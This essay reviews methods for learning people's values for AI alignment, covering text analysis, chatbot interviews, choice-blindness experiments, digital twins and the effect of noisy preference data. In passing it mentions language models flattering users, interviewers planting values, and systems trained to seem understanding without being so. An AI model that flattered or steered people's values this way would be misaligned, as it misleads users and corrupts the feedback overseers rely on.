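Ruth calls the church a waste of Sundays in a message to her sister, who can't stand the place, but writes to their mother that the flowers looked lovely. She sarcastically calls a stranger who would turn away methadone patients "a real humanitarian" and pastes his post into a group chat so her friends can laugh at it, which puts his opinion into her records. At a staff meeting, Dee writes a page in favour of charging for missed appointments because nobody else will make the case.

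Some people also write far more than others. If the stranger posts thirty times a day and Ruth posts once a week, an average over posts gives him 210 times her weight. Ruth also writes more about some topics than others. She constantly complains about work and hardly ever mentions sleep, although she told her friend that sleep mattered to her.

### Counting words

Early software for finding values in text mostly counted words. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked 767 online workers to write for six minutes about the values that guided their lives, and for another six about what they had done in the past week. The workers also completed an older Schwartz questionnaire, which covers ten basic values instead of 19. Software grouped words that tended to occur together, which gave 16 themes in the essays on values and 27 in the essays on the week.

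The themes matched the questionnaire only weakly. Writing about honesty, for example, was correlated with valuing benevolence, but accounted for less than 4% of the differences between people. One worker wrote of trying to "maintain a moral standing with everyone I meet", yet their benevolence score on the questionnaire was barely above the average of their own scores. Boyd and colleagues think the questionnaire missed something. The worker may also have wanted to sound good in an essay about values.

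The essays on values predicted the themes of the essays on the week better than the questionnaire did. Their themes were linked to 14 of the 27 weekly themes, compared with 6 for the questionnaire. Boyd and colleagues conclude that asking people to write about their values is more informative than giving them a questionnaire. But the comparison favours the essays, because someone who mentions her children whenever she writes will do so in both essays. Sixteen themes also have more chances of a link than ten questionnaire scores. However, the pattern recurred in the Facebook posts of about 130,000 people, after the researchers had removed the words that the two sets of themes shared.

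Later researchers collected words for each value on Schwartz's list. Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested such a dictionary on texts by more than 180,000 people and found correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 with questionnaire answers for seven of the ten values. Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, made a Chinese version with 8,906 words. They had 230 people write two short passages and answer a questionnaire, and the correlations between the two ranged from −0.11 for security to 0.19 for stimulation.

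A correlation of 0.2 is too weak to predict much about an individual. If Ruth's writing scores higher than Martin's on some value, her questionnaire score will also be higher about 56% of the time (assuming bell-shaped scores), compared with 50% by chance. Noise in the questionnaire can't explain a correlation this low, because these questionnaires commonly have a reliability of around 0.7, and a perfect measure of the same thing would still correlate with them at more than 0.8.

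One problem with counting value words is that the count ignores what the sentence means. Chen and Ye point out that "I don't think integrity is important" contains the same value word as "I think integrity is important". They therefore counted the negations in each sentence and scored its value words negatively if the number was odd. This works for their example, but if Ruth wrote that the people at her mother's church aren't kind, the rule would count the sentence against kindness, even though she is complaining because she values it.

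### Language models as readers

A language model can usually tell that Ruth is complaining. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024), two GPT models estimated personality traits from users' Facebook posts, and the estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' self-reports. But personality traits aren't values, since Ruth can be an anxious person without valuing anxiety.

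*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) directly tested whether a language model could predict people's values from their chats. Over several weeks, twenty people in their twenties sent an average of 159 messages each about their daily lives to a chatbot called Day. A language model then read each person's chats and filled in Schwartz's 57-question form as it predicted that person would. On the six-point scale, the model matched people's own answers 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guesses would come within one point at most half the time, and always answering 4 might well beat random guessing.

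The correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.58, which looks much better than any result from word counts. But it seems to compare the values with one another across the whole group. Most people rate kindness above power, so a model could produce a fairly high correlation this way without learning anything about a particular person.

The individual errors are more instructive. One man had rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. Not mentioning something is poor evidence of not caring about it, as Ruth's sleep shows. But when he read the model's explanation, he began to agree with it: "I just don't think about it." Perhaps he had learned something about himself, or perhaps he had given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. A woman who had rated care for nature 5 thought the model's rating of 2 was fair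 because she did little about it. On most philosophical accounts of valuing, though, a person can value something and still neglect it.

Fifteen of the 20 participants preferred the profile from their own questionnaire when shown both profiles without labels. The five who preferred the model's version had some good reasons. One had misread several questions, and another said Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of a scale.

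Both cases raise the question of why the questionnaire should be the standard. *Value Portrait* (2025) defends treating questionnaire answers as the truth about a person's values because the questionnaire asks how similar a description is to the person's own thoughts, which leaves less temptation to give the respectable answer. But it concedes that people may not know their own values. *EAVIT* (2025) argues for using text because a selfish person won't admit on a form to not caring about others but may show it online. To test this, *EAVIT* gave GPT-4 the questionnaire answers of 20 people, had it write opinions as those people, and recovered the answers from what it wrote. This shows that the software can find values that GPT-4 put into a text on purpose, but the selfish person's posts would be a harder test.

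Even careful readers disagree about what a text expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) trained 1,079 Americans in Schwartz's 19 values and had each of them rate how strongly 30 posts from X expressed each value. For a post saying that not every disability is visible, everyone saw concern for others and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. The average correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.201, which is low partly because most ratings were zero, so a small difference can change the whole ranking.

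GPT-4o did slightly worse than another person, at 0.165. After training on the averaged ratings of 600 posts that people had largely agreed about, it reached 0.294. A version that also used a reader's answers to 25 calibration questions reached 0.334. So a trained model can predict how Ruth will read a post better than Martin's reading can. The model has an advantage because it predicts an average, which leaves out each reader's quirks.

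For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly readers held a value predicted how much of it they saw in other people's posts. A reader's judgment that a post expresses achievement is therefore partly evidence about the reader. Epstein and colleagues never asked the people who wrote the posts what they valued, so even a perfect score would show only that the model's judgments match readers' judgments, which may themselves be wrong when a post is ironic or quotes someone else.

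### Slogans and take-home exams

*Full-Stack Alignment* objects to a practice it calls "values-as-text", in which developers write down principles, or collect statements from the public, and rely on a language model to work out what they require. The practice doesn't specify what a value is, so any sentence can count as one. "Family Values" might stand for visiting elderly parents, or only show which side the writer is on. If someone has talked with a chatbot for an hour, the statement might even be one the chatbot suggested and the person accepted because it sounded fine.

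The second complaint is that such text gives little guidance in new cases. Suppose developers instruct a system to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction could support giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. The developers can add "be safe" or "be honest", but knowing how a system behaves with two principles doesn't tell them how it will behave with three.

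The proposed alternative is a "thick model of value", which sets a format for values but leaves their content open, as a grammar restricts a sentence's form but not its subject. In the version *Full-Stack Alignment* describes most fully, a value is something a person attends to when making a choice and cares about for more than its usefulness. One person wanted ChatGPT to tell a Christian girl considering an abortion not to have one, because the Bible forbids it. On reflection, the person was attending to things like whether the girl had a chance to consult trusted mentors. Someone who had wanted the opposite advice could share that concern, and a developer could check whether an answer met it.

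Besides being tidy, this format suits a Humean constructivist because it records what Ruth attends to in a choice. That is close to what she takes as a reason, which is the input Street's theory needs. The phrase "Family Values" can appear on a poster without anyone taking anything as a reason.

A defender of plain text can reply that language models already interpret it well enough. A good tutor told to be helpful doesn't need a formal structure to know that she shouldn't write the exam. *Full-Stack Alignment* itself calls models' ability to interpret such instructions remarkable, and the trained model in *Whose Values?* matched people's readings of posts more closely than another person did. Besides, "chances to consult trusted mentors" is also text, and some model will have to decide who counts as a trusted mentor.

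This reply is strong for the exam, where a sensible reader can infer the instruction's purpose, but weaker for the slogan. The words "Family Values" don't show what this particular writer meant by them, so even a model that reads well can only guess from what such writers usually mean. The format would therefore help most when people state their values, because it makes them supply what a slogan leaves out.

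There is little direct evidence on either side. In a trial that used interviews to elicit values of this kind, 89% of participants called the process and its result fair, but this doesn't show that the values guide a system any better. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes thick models as still mostly theoretical.

The closest thing to a comparison comes from Yun and colleagues, who had a language model answer questions about wealth, community and personal matters in each participant's place. One version used the raw chats and another used the person's 19 questionnaire scores. On a scale from 0% (not like me at all) to 100% (very much like me), participants rated the chat-based answers 77% and the score-based ones 73%. The raw text did at least as well as the profile, but the profile contains no reasons, so it is hardly a thick model. Participants were also rating tone along with opinion, and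 with 20 people, a four-point gap could also be chance.

### Forecasts of a verdict

Those answers were opinions about wealth and community that the participants hadn't given. Language models increasingly supply such judgments in place of human annotators and survey respondents, because they are cheap and don't get tired. Delphi's verdicts were an early example, since the model was trained to predict what a worker would have written.

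Suppose a model that has read all Ruth's messages predicts that she would give the kidney to the patient who has waited longest. Ruth hasn't considered the case, so the prediction can't be her considered judgment. It may still be good evidence of something she values, as a close friend's prediction would be. But the prediction draws only on her messages and on what the model has learned about people in general, so where her messages provide no evidence, it describes other people. It also leaves out what might have happened if she had thought about the case. For example, she might have remembered the childless man who kept being passed over.

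The quality of such evidence depends on how well the forecasts fit individuals. The largest test so far, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,784 Americans and 164 outcomes across 19 studies. It gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and spending, had it answer new questions as that person would, and put the same new questions to the person. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the model's and the person's answers as a share of the scale's range, so predicting a 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. The correlation between the two sets of answers shows how well the model predicts which people will give higher answers than others.

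| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The model, told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| The model, told 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The model, given over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding the 500 answers to age, income, religion, party and the other demographic facts made no detectable difference to the model's accuracy, but it did help the model rank people. Suppose two similar people would answer 2 and 4. The model might predict 3 for both from demographic facts alone, and 3 and 5 with the full answers. Both predictions are still off by one point, but the person who would give the higher answer now has the higher prediction.

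Earlier tests reported far more encouraging headline accuracies of 85% and 88%. The 88% is the twins' accuracy of 72% divided by people's consistency when asked the same questions again. Both tests also used well-known surveys and experiments that may have been in the models' training data. The earlier of the two also reported a much higher correlation, but it was calculated across questions for each person. As with the 0.58 from the chats, a model can score well on that measure by predicting which answers are popular.

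Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't help in the test, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23, though the models tested are from 2025 and better ones have appeared since. For a constructivist, the kind of error matters as much as its size. The twins' answers were closer to those of twins built from demographic facts alone than to those of the people they were supposed to represent, so values constructed from Ruth's twin would largely be those of women of her age, education and party.

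The twins' average answer was off by 0.35 standard deviations, even though individual errors could cancel out in an average. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from surveying only about ten people. Surveying more people reduces that error, but adding more twins wouldn't correct a bias they share. The twins' answers were also less spread out than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, so a group of twins looks more united than the people it represents. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, or moderate politics.

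Some of the errors had a consistent direction. The twins' answers showed more trust in people, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more acceptance of algorithms that screen job applicants than their human counterparts' answers did. A company that surveyed twins instead of applicants would underestimate how much people mind this kind of screening.

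## Questions designed to bring out what people endorse

A value learner can ask Ruth what she values, just as a company can ask applicants how they feel about screening by algorithm. But people will answer almost anything, including a request to score "Hi there!" out of 100, so their answers may not show what they endorse. Stuart Armstrong and the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, have each designed ways of asking meant to address this. Armstrong keeps each question so short that it hardly disturbs the person, while the institute's interviewer keeps asking questions until the person has found words for what she cares about.

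### Preferences inside mental models

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't infer what people value from their behaviour without an added assumption, and Armstrong proposed one in his later research programme. People think about situations with rough mental models, and within a model they often find one situation better than another along a single dimension. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. Suppose Ruth imagines arriving late for her mother's birthday. She pictures a table, a cake and her mother looking at the clock, and she winces. Within that model, she prefers being on time. But she hasn't ranked everything that could happen that day, and we can't tell from the wince whether she would leave a patient waiting to get there.

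A partial preference is more informative than a choice because it includes the person's mental model of the options. If we could have seen Sam's model of the wasabi, we would have known that Sam thought it was avocado.

Armstrong's example is a person who wants to date someone because they expect it to make them happy and respected. If they are deluded about that, Armstrong takes their preferences to be for happiness and respect, and an AI acting on those preferences would steer them away from the date. This is sensible when the date is a means to something else. But many people in love want that particular person, whether or not it brings them respect. An AI that misread their model and treated the relationship only as a means to happiness and respect would wrongly break up the couple.

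The programme also counts preferences about what kind of person to be, and preferences about other preferences, such as wanting a simple moral system. Both Ruth's craving for the next video and her wish to be rid of it could therefore be inputs, unlike in Street's 2008 theory.

Armstrong thinks that starting from partial preferences is one of the assumptions people have to build into an AI. He doesn't present any of this as a discovery about what values are. A reader of the programme pointed out that once somebody has chosen a procedure and a model of the human, the AI has no "actual preferences" left to check its answer against. Armstrong replied that this was one reason he writes of constructing preferences rather than learning them. That puts him close to the constructivists, and like them, he has to defend his starting point.

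### One question, perhaps two

Ruth uses only a few of her mental models on an ordinary day, so somebody has to ask her questions to reach the others. *One-step hypothetical preferences* proposes brief hypothetical questions, each the first intervention in a short period, with answers as close as possible to "an unvarnished initial reaction". This is meant to stop the AI from changing the person's values when it should reflect them. Answers to brief questions may still conflict, because different phrasings may trigger different models of the same issue or different judgments within one model. The answer may also depend on when the question is asked and who asks it.

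*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) applies the idea to a person's attitude to a violin. An agent could explore that attitude thoroughly if it could ask unlimited questions, each in its own counterfactual scenario, but a real agent can ask only one question, or perhaps two, before the attitude changes and makes later answers less reliable.

Suppose the violin belongs to Ruth and came from the same grandfather as the ugly armchair. It has been in a cupboard for years, and she has forgotten she owns it and has no view about it. If she is first asked whether she would sell it for £500, she starts to think of it as an object with a price, but if she is first asked whether her grandfather played it well, she starts to think of it as his. Either way, she may form a firm preference about the violin. The question would then have created the preference it was meant to reveal,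 which psychologists call a constructed preference, and nobody could tell this from her answer.

The scheme also has to find the model behind Ruth's words. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that nobody yet has a principled way to decide which of a person's models of the world the AI should match. An AI that models Ruth purely to predict her will tend to describe her at a very low level, perhaps as cells. Her values appear only at a more abstract level, and the AI can't identify that level just by predicting her well.

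The choice of level can matter a great deal. In the discussion under the essay, its author considers someone who wants to stay healthy. An AI could represent this goal with an abstract idea of health or a description of the state of every organ. Today the two would have much the same results, but with better technology, someone who cares about health in the abstract might happily become a cyborg, while someone who cares about the organs would be horrified.

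A commenter replied that travellers learn the values of foreigners reasonably well even though brains encode things differently. The author answered that travellers can talk to people and work out which concepts they are using. Language models strengthen the commenter's point, because they already use a word like "healthy" much as people do. But they learned this from everybody's text, which supports a good guess about what Ruth means by health without showing which state inside her is her model of it, and she may never have considered becoming a cyborg.

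### An interview that ends in a card

The Meaning Alignment Institute's method doesn't require direct access to people's minds. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define values by the criteria that a person attends to when making a choice and cares about for more than their usefulness. This definition builds on the work of the philosopher Charles Taylor and is similar to the one used in the thick models in *Full-Stack Alignment*. A value is a set of such criteria that the person often uses together in the same kind of choice.

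Their example is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. You check that the place is open and that it allows the intimacy you want. Only the intimacy is part of a value, because it is the only one of the two that people cherish.

The result is a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to. Cards can show how people who name the same value differ in what they attend to. Of three people who value honesty, one might attend to the limits of the methods behind a claim, another to phrasings that a listener could misread, and another to a bodily feeling of openness or constriction while speaking.

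People don't usually talk like this, so a chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed them. Each participant picked one of three messages a user might send an AI. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from the parent of a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and the third asked what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. The chatbot asked what an AI should consider in its reply. If the participant offered a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value, or about someone they admired who did, and what that person would notice. It then checked that the participant's criteria weren't just a means to something else. Another prompt turned the criteria into a card, which the participant could edit until satisfied.

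Suppose Ruth picks the homework and says that children need discipline. The chatbot asks what discipline is good for and whether she remembers an example. She remembers her mother sitting with her at the kitchen table until she got the fractions right. The guidance on her card might then be to look for moments when the boy could ask for help without feeling stupid, which the word "discipline" alone probably wouldn't have suggested.

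Klingefjord and colleagues tried this on 500 Americans, a sample representative in age, sex and political affiliation. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card, including some who had begun with "Abortion is murder". After the researchers merged duplicates, 85 values remained. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well. A language model also graded the opening messages for ideology, and people who began with slogans were as likely as anyone else to say their values expressed what they cared about.

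### What approval can show

This approval makes it unlikely that the cards were often plainly wrong, because participants could correct them. For a constructivist it carries extra weight because it is an endorsement, which no click can be. Ruth endorses her card if she reads it and says "yes, that's it".

But a language model wrote the card in warm, flattering language after fifteen minutes of friendly attention. Few people would object to a card that credits them with helping others find clarity. To know whether the card captures what Ruth in particular values, we would need to see whether she can pick it out from cards written for other people or would be just as pleased with Martin's.

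Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants some cards from interviews about the message they had picked and some from interviews about the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply to the message they had picked. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards from the same message and 38.3% of the others. The researchers conclude that the values generalise to new situations. Cards vague enough to suit any situation would produce the same figures, but participants turned down more than 60% of the cards, so they weren't simply approving of everything. The software had also picked cards close in theme to each person's own, which would tend to narrow the gap between the two percentages.

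Klingefjord and colleagues argue that cards are hard to fake, because only someone who has lived by a value knows what to attend to. That is plausible when a person writes alone, but in the interview GPT-4 can suggest what to attend to, and the participant only has to agree.

Participants also reported leaving the interview with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. The researchers count this in the method's favour, and they may be right, but people would also feel this way if the interview had given them a new value. This may have happened to the man in Yun and colleagues' study who began to agree with the model's low score for national security.

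### Defending answers they never gave

One safeguard is to ask people for their reasons, assuming that someone who can explain an answer really holds it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this assumption with a magic trick. They gave 160 people in a Swedish park a clipboard with 12 moral statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether an act that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The rest rated statements about issues then in the news, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight terrorism.

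Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a new version underneath, in which "forbidden" had become "permitted". Their ratings stayed the same. A researcher then asked them to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now had the opposite meaning. After each one, the researcher summed up the position ("so you do agree that…", for instance) to make sure the participant had understood it.

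Participants noticed, or later claimed to have noticed, 47% of the reversals, usually saying that they must have misread the question. They accepted the rest, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the participants' explanations. Counting only the raters' unanimous judgments, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

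A lack of opinion doesn't explain all of the missed reversals. Hall and colleagues left out neutral ratings, and the undetected reversals shifted ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People with more extreme ratings noticed more often, but nearly a third of the reversals from one end of the scale to the other went undetected. Participants who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing than the rest. Political activists were better at catching reversals of current issues than of abstract principles.

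Wu's participants also praised AI answers they had rejected, but most people care less about morning stars and chatbots than about war and surveillance. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in these "choice blindness" experiments even come to like the swapped option more within seconds.

So a fluent reason doesn't prove that the speaker had the attitude before anyone asked, but it can still be informative. Someone who wants to forbid surveillance of email probably also dislikes terrorism. If the paper in front of her shows her favouring surveillance, she can defend that position with a concern she does have. This fits Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers. Her explanation is evidence that she values safety, but it doesn't show how she weighs safety against privacy, which a constructivist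 also needs to know.

Hall and colleagues consider the harsher readings that the attitudes weren't real or that the scale failed to measure them. They resist both, since that would mean either that half of Sweden has no views on its most visible moral debates or that most surveys are meaningless. They also suggest that some participants showed a healthy openness. A more mundane possibility is that participants may have trusted a sheet with their own handwriting on it, especially when a researcher in a park had just told them what they thought. An interviewer that writes a card and asks "is this what you care about?" puts people in a similar position. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* notes that stage magicians call one such technique "forcing", in which the performer picks the card and the spectator reports a free choice.

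### Brief questions and long ones

Armstrong's questions and the institute's interview each have the weakness that the other tries to avoid. Set out in steps, the problem is this:

1. A constructivist's procedure needs attitudes that Ruth holds, and not ones that the questioner gave her.
2. A brief question collects whatever comes to mind first, which Ruth might reject after some thought.
3. To find out what she would stand by, the questioner has to give her time, follow-up questions and considerations that hadn't occurred to her.
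4. These affect which answer she ends up standing by.
5. So a brief question can miss what she endorses, and a long interview can record what the interviewer led her to endorse.

One short question is enough to bring out some convictions. Ruth took about a minute to answer the stranger who would turn away methadone patients, and she would say the same after a year of reflection. Short questions work least well on matters she is torn about or has never considered, which are the ones a value learner most needs to ask about.

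Even if a question affects an answer, it may not have supplied that answer. If a friend's question reminds Ruth of the childless man who kept being passed over for a kidney, her answer changes, but she already cared about fairness. In the discussion under Armstrong's violin example, a commenter asks whether the original answer, rather than the later ones, might be the tainted one. That seems right about the kidney but is less clear about the violin, where Ruth had no earlier concern for the question to bring to mind. To check whether a new judgment fits her other values, we would already have to know those values, which is what we were asking the questions to learn.

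If the procedure instead takes Ruth's quick answers and carries out the reflection itself, someone decides which considerations it includes and in what order, and Ruth has no chance to object.

### Asking again, and measuring the push

The easiest precaution is to ask again later. If Ruth answered as she did because the interviewer was charming, that answer should fade within a month, whereas her concern for fairness should remain. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) turns a similar idea into a formal constraint on AI systems. It takes the word "constructive" mainly from psychology and the study of learning, where it means that people form their preferences through interaction, and it treats every attempt to elicit a preference as an intervention in that preference. Its "reflective endorsement" condition requires that a person's dissatisfaction with her whole interaction with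 a system, judged by the preferences she has at the end, stay below a set level.

This would catch an interview that Ruth later regrets, but not one that permanently changed her, because the changed Ruth would be judging it. Similarly, Hall and colleagues think some of the reversals of opinion their trick produced might have become permanent if they hadn't explained the trick to people afterwards.

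To help with this, a value learner could have Ruth talk to two models with different instructions, and to a person as well, and keep what all the conversations have in common. If only one interviewer finds that she values tradition, tradition may be the interviewer's idea. The method needs care, because people have good reasons to say different things to different listeners, as Ruth does with her mother and her sister. Agreement can also mislead, because language models learn from much the same text and several of them could lead her to the same fashionable value.

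Kanwal and Tran also propose to limit influence directly. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those she would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention:

shift at time t = distance between (expected preferences with the system) and (expected preferences under the baseline)

No single shift may exceed one limit, and the sum of the shifts over the whole period may not exceed another. A researcher can't observe Ruth both with and without the interview, so they would have to compare groups. Suppose 200 people volunteer for an interview and a random half get it. A month later, both halves rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 10. If the average is 6.5 among those interviewed and 5 among the others, the interview raised the average rating by about 1.5 points. If it instead raised half of the interviewed group's ratings by 2 and lowered the other half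 by 2, the two groups' averages would match, but comparing the spread of ratings could help detect the shifts.

Such an experiment would be inexpensive, and we would learn more about the values cards from it than from another satisfaction survey. It couldn't show whether the interviewer pushed people toward the 1.5-point change or helped them discover what they already valued. Kanwal and Tran accept that influence is sometimes good, and that a human tutor may be a fairer baseline for a teaching system than no intervention. They also require that the system not increase errors in the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences, which helps a little. If people care more about tradition because the interviewer misinformed them about history, we can discount the change, but most changes of heart don't involve a factual error.

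*Constructive Alignment* presents a framework without experiments and leaves others to choose the limits and measure of distance. Kanwal and Tran say these choices involve moral commitments. A strict limit protects Ruth from a manipulative interviewer, but it also restricts how much a good question can influence her.

### Asking users whether the AI got it right

One could also ask users how well the system did after it has acted. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, October 2026) provides a questionnaire for this. Users rate 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight concern "value understanding", such as whether the system "can put itself in my shoes" or knows why the user prefers a certain action. The other five concern "value manifestation" and are all complaints, such as that the system "led me away from what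 I wanted". The complaints are scored in reverse, so a 2 becomes a 4. The overall score is the average of the two sets' averages. A system whose users feel understood but dislike what it does might score 4 for understanding and 2 for manifestation, which gives it 3 overall.

The team began with 1,429 statements from earlier questionnaires and cut them to 274. Seven experts rated how relevant these were, and the team kept 106. About 600 people then watched or read one of six scenarios, including a household robot and a medical robot that enforces health goals against its user's will, and rated the AI on all 106 statements. The team used statistics to find groups of statements that people answered alike, which produced the two sets, and confirmed them in a second sample of about 260 people. Answers within each set are highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.9 (the maximum is 1).

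The researchers also checked that the scale could distinguish better behaviour from worse. In one pair of scenarios, a driverless car either waited for oncoming traffic or made a risky turn. In the other, a travel assistant either planned a budget trip to London, England, or mistook the destination for London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. Manifestation scores differed by 0.81 standard deviations between the two car scenarios and 0.96 between the two assistant scenarios, while understanding scores differed by only 0.24 and 0.45.

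These results show that the scale measures something, but it may not be values. An assistant that makes a booking for the wrong London has misunderstood a word, and could still have exactly the traveller's values. The scale also correlates at about 0.6 with a standard measure of trust in automation, so users may partly be rating competence. Every statement about manifestation is a complaint and every statement about understanding is favourable, so the statements may divide into two sets partly because people respond differently to positive and negative wording.

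The scale's makers say that it measures perceived alignment, and most of the people they tested it on were judging a system they had watched but not used. They did no retest because they thought the perception should change with each interaction. Users don't report their values in any of the 13 statements, so the answers can't serve as inputs to a constructivist's procedure, though they could show that something has gone wrong with the inputs. If Ruth says that the assistant built from her data keeps leading her away from what she wants, its developer should recheck the data.

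Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers could also train AI systems to score well on the scale, but warn that such a system might learn to seem to understand users without doing so. They recommend pairing the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression. The OpenAI update that made its model flatter users gives some idea of what could happen without those measures.

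## How wrong inputs change the constructed values

Suppose the developer rechecks Ruth's data and finds some inputs that don't reflect her attitudes. She gave a few ratings only to close a pop-up, and some of the data came from her nephew, who once borrowed her phone for an evening. Depending on how the procedure handles these inputs, they may cancel out, or a single careless tap may remove two of Ruth's real convictions from the values it constructs.

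In Rawls's example, fair bets guarantee a fair result. But if a bookmaker writes down bets that nobody placed, the payout has no such claim to be fair, however carefully he adds it up. The same argument applies to constructed values:

1. A person's constructed values are whatever the right procedure yields from her evaluative attitudes.
2. Her clicks, choices, ratings and messages are not those attitudes, and they sometimes misrepresent them.
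3. A procedure can yield different values from different inputs.
4. So running the right procedure on her data need not yield her constructed values.

The conclusion is weak, because the data may be good or the errors may make no difference. But it means a constructivist can't argue that the result must be right just because the procedure was.

### Stipulating the data

Constructivists choose their own starting points, and some have started from choices or desires. A developer might therefore define Ruth's values as whatever the procedure constructs from her logs. The logs could then never misrepresent her values, because her values would have no other source.

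This is consistent, but it implies that the nephew changed Ruth's values by borrowing her phone. A server fault that recorded every click twice would change them too. The developer will want to exclude the nephew's clicks because they aren't Ruth's. But who clicked seems to matter only if clicks count because of what they show about the person. In that case, the log is again evidence about Ruth, and it can be wrong.

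Stipulation also takes away Ruth's reason to care about the result. A Humean can tell her that a conclusion follows from things she already values, so rejecting it means giving up one of them. That argument fails if the conclusion follows only from a record of her thumb movements, because she can reject it without giving up anything she values. This hardly matters for a film recommender, because its developer can make viewing time the target without calling it anybody's values.

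### When half the answers are random

Suppose developers want to know how much people care about confidentiality, so they ask them to choose between reply A, which keeps a patient's secret, and reply B, which doesn't. If everyone has a view and A's true score is 2 higher, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 88% will choose A. Now suppose half the answers come from people who have no view and pick at random.

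share choosing A = ½ × 88% + ½ × 50% = 69%

fitted gap = ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80

The fitted gap is 40% of the true gap, and collecting more answers of the same kind will only make the developers more confident in the fitted value.

Random answers do little harm if every question attracts the same share of them, because all the gaps shrink and their order stays the same. But the kidney studies found that people's answers are steadier on some questions than on others. Suppose everyone has a settled view on politeness, but only 40% of people have one on confidentiality and the rest answer at random. If those 40% care about confidentiality as much as people care about politeness, confidentiality gets 40% of the weight of politeness. If they care twice as much, with a true gap of 2 against 1 for politeness, politeness still comes out ahead, by 1.00 to 0.80.

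Training can magnify such a difference. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for an ideal version of RLHF:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

Here k measures how hard the developers push the model towards high scores. Suppose the assistant chooses between a polite reply and one that protects a secret, and both were equally likely before training. The polite reply's 0.2 lead in score makes the assistant choose it 55% of the time with k = 1 and 88% of the time with k = 10.

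If half the people in a group don't care about confidentiality because they have considered the two replies and find them equally good, the group really does care less about it. But someone with no view has abstained, and we don't normally count an abstention as half a vote for each side.

Developers who know that half the answers are random can recover the true gap. They subtract the random choices of A, which are 25% of all answers, and find that the other half of the answers favour A by 44 to 6, or 88%. However, A would also get 69% of all answers if everyone had a weak preference with a gap of 0.80. Asking everyone twice would help distinguish the two cases. If people's two choices are independent, they will repeat their answer 57% of the time if everyone has the weak preference, and 65% of the time if half have a strong preference and half have none.

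Answers biased in one direction can reverse a gap, although random answers can't. If B is the shorter reply and everyone without a view picks it for that reason, only 44% will choose A and the fitted gap will be −0.24. Real errors may well be biased in this way, as in Ghafouri and colleagues' study, where the inconsistent raters tended to be lenient.

### When coherence removes errors and when it keeps them

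Constructivists usually do more than add up answers. If they use reflective equilibrium, we might expect a careless rating to drop out because it doesn't fit. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics* (2022), propose applying this method to data. Researchers would compare formal principles with moral intuitions measured in representative samples, and change or abandon one or the other when they conflict. In one example, an algorithm that gives kidneys to patients in better general health seems reasonable at first. Tests then show that it disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses, so the researchers revise it.

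Suppose a crude procedure of this kind has five of Ruth's judgments about whom to serve first at the pharmacy. It compares two principles, keeps the one that fits more of the judgments, and discards any judgment that doesn't fit it. Then Ruth taps "agree" on a sixth statement to close a pop-up.

| Judgment | P1: greatest need first | P2: longest wait first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A man in severe pain goes before someone who came earlier for hay fever tablets | Fits | Conflicts |
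| 2. A mother with a feverish baby goes before someone who came earlier for vitamins | Fits | Conflicts |
| 3. A woman who is the sickest and has waited longest goes first | Fits | Fits |
| 4. A man who has waited an hour goes before a newcomer who is slightly worse off | Conflicts | Fits |
| 5. A patient whom staff have passed over twice goes before a slightly sicker newcomer | Conflicts | Fits |
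| 6. Someone who came early for shampoo goes before a man with chest pains (careless tap) | Conflicts | Fits |

The principles tie at three each on the first five judgments. The careless tap puts P2 ahead four to three, so the procedure adopts P2 and discards judgments 1 and 2. Under P2, the feverish baby has to wait. The procedure keeps the rating Ruth didn't mean, and because that rating agrees with everything else in her constructed values, nobody who inspects them will see anything wrong with it.

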